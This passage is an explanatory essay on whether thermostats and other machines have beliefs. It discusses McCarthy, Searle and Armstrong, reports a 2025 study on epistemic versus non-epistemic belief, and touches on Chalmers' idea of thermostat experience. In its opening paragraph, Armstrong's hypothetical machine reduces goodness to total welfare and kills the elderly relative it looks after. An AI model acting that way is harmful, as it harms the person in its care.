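Armstrong's main example was goodness. A good person is usually also loyal, honest and considerate. Suppose someone reduces goodness to a single principle, such as increasing humanity's total welfare, and builds a machine that follows it. If this machine had to look after an elderly relative, it might kill her quickly because that would benefit everyone else. A machine designed to preserve the whole web of connected qualities would look after her as a good person would, and would probably have other good qualities its designers had not thought to list.

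Armstrong made the same argument about belief. He thought the unstated question was whether a machine with such beliefs could reason as a person does, an ability that neither McCarthy's definition nor Searle's mentions. Armstrong argued that broad definitions are more likely to preserve properties that nobody has listed, and concluded that Searle was right for partly the right reasons. As evidence against McCarthy's narrow approach, he cited the failure of symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence with explicit symbols and rules.

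The argument is a good warning about what to expect from a machine described as having beliefs. But a machine that meets a broad definition is sure to have a property the definition doesn't list only if that property depends on the listed ones. Suppose an engineer makes a thermostat "nervous" by letting its switch flicker near the threshold, and "dogmatic" by widening the gap between its two switching temperatures. The thermostat now has crude versions of two items on Searle's list, but it reasons no better. Armstrong accepted that a machine could think without having the whole web. The important question is therefore which parts of the web make reasoning possible, and a broad definition does not identify them.

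The evidence from symbolic AI is also weak. McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs went well beyond covariation, and a research programme can fail for reasons unrelated to its founders' definition of belief.

McCarthy and Searle agreed that a thermostat cannot reason, which may be the unstated question behind whether it has beliefs. If they distinguished simple beliefs from human-like ones, they could agree about thermostats, provided nobody inferred the properties of one kind from the other. They might still disagree about which kind should be called simply "belief". Armstrong thought such questions can have wrong answers. For example, a definition of "chair" is bad if it counts a mobile phone as a chair whenever someone sits on it. A reader replied that a phone might make an excellent chair for a two-legged creature the size of a hamster. Both points are reasonable, because whether a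 definition is good depends on who uses the word and for what purpose.

### How ordinary speakers use the word

Searle appealed to our present concept of belief, and so assumed that there is only one. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) tested a similar assumption in three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States, reported in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*. They distinguished *epistemic* beliefs, whose main role is to represent the world accurately, from non-epistemic beliefs, which serve purposes such as loyalty or emotional comfort.

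In one study, 383 participants each read a short story about someone's belief. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his friend John has stolen money from a humanitarian organization, but he takes John to be innocent. In the epistemic version, the rumour doesn't fit what Adam knows about John, but strong evidence would change his mind. In the non-epistemic version, Adam wants to be loyal and would have trouble accepting even strong evidence. Participants then chose between pairs of descriptions. The table compares their choices across all the stories.

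| More common for non-epistemic beliefs | Alternative | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| He "believes" it | He "thinks" it | 2.4 |
| He "decided to believe" it | He "decided whether to believe" it | 2.7 |
| He simply believes it | He believes it with some probability | 1.7 |

An odds ratio of 2.4 means that if half of the participants chose "believes" for an epistemic belief, about 71% would choose it for a non-epistemic one. The differences remained after Vesga and colleagues accounted for how certain the characters seemed.

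In another study, 723 participants made the reverse inference. Some read that Alex said "I believe that there is alien life on earth", while Blaine made the same claim with "I think". On average, they judged Blaine more likely than Alex to follow the evidence, care about accuracy and change their mind. Vesga and colleagues report that people in the remaining study also predicted different behaviour from the two kinds of believer.

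All these stories were about people, so they don't show whether ordinary speakers would count thermostats as believers. But they cast doubt on the idea that "belief" has a single web of connotations. Searle's list includes dogmatic beliefs, superstitious beliefs and blind faith, which fit the non-epistemic kind better. A belief about whether there is beer in the fridge may have none of those features. Flores likewise observes that English speakers mostly use "belief" for things like religious faith, while philosophers usually mean ordinary factual beliefs.

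A thermostat's state is closer to the epistemic kind of belief, because it usually follows the temperature and expresses no loyalty. But participants also associated epistemic beliefs with willingness to change one's mind given new evidence, and a thermostat can respond only to its own temperature.

### Belief and experience

Whether a thermostat believes anything is a different question from whether it feels anything. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and someone with a fever can feel cold without believing that the room is cold. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers asked what it might be like to be a thermostat. He considered progressively simpler systems, including slugs and small neural networks, and found no obvious point where experience must disappear. He therefore took seriously the possibility that a thermostat with three states has three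 extremely simple kinds of experience. Even if it does, those experiences need not include the thought that the room is too cold.
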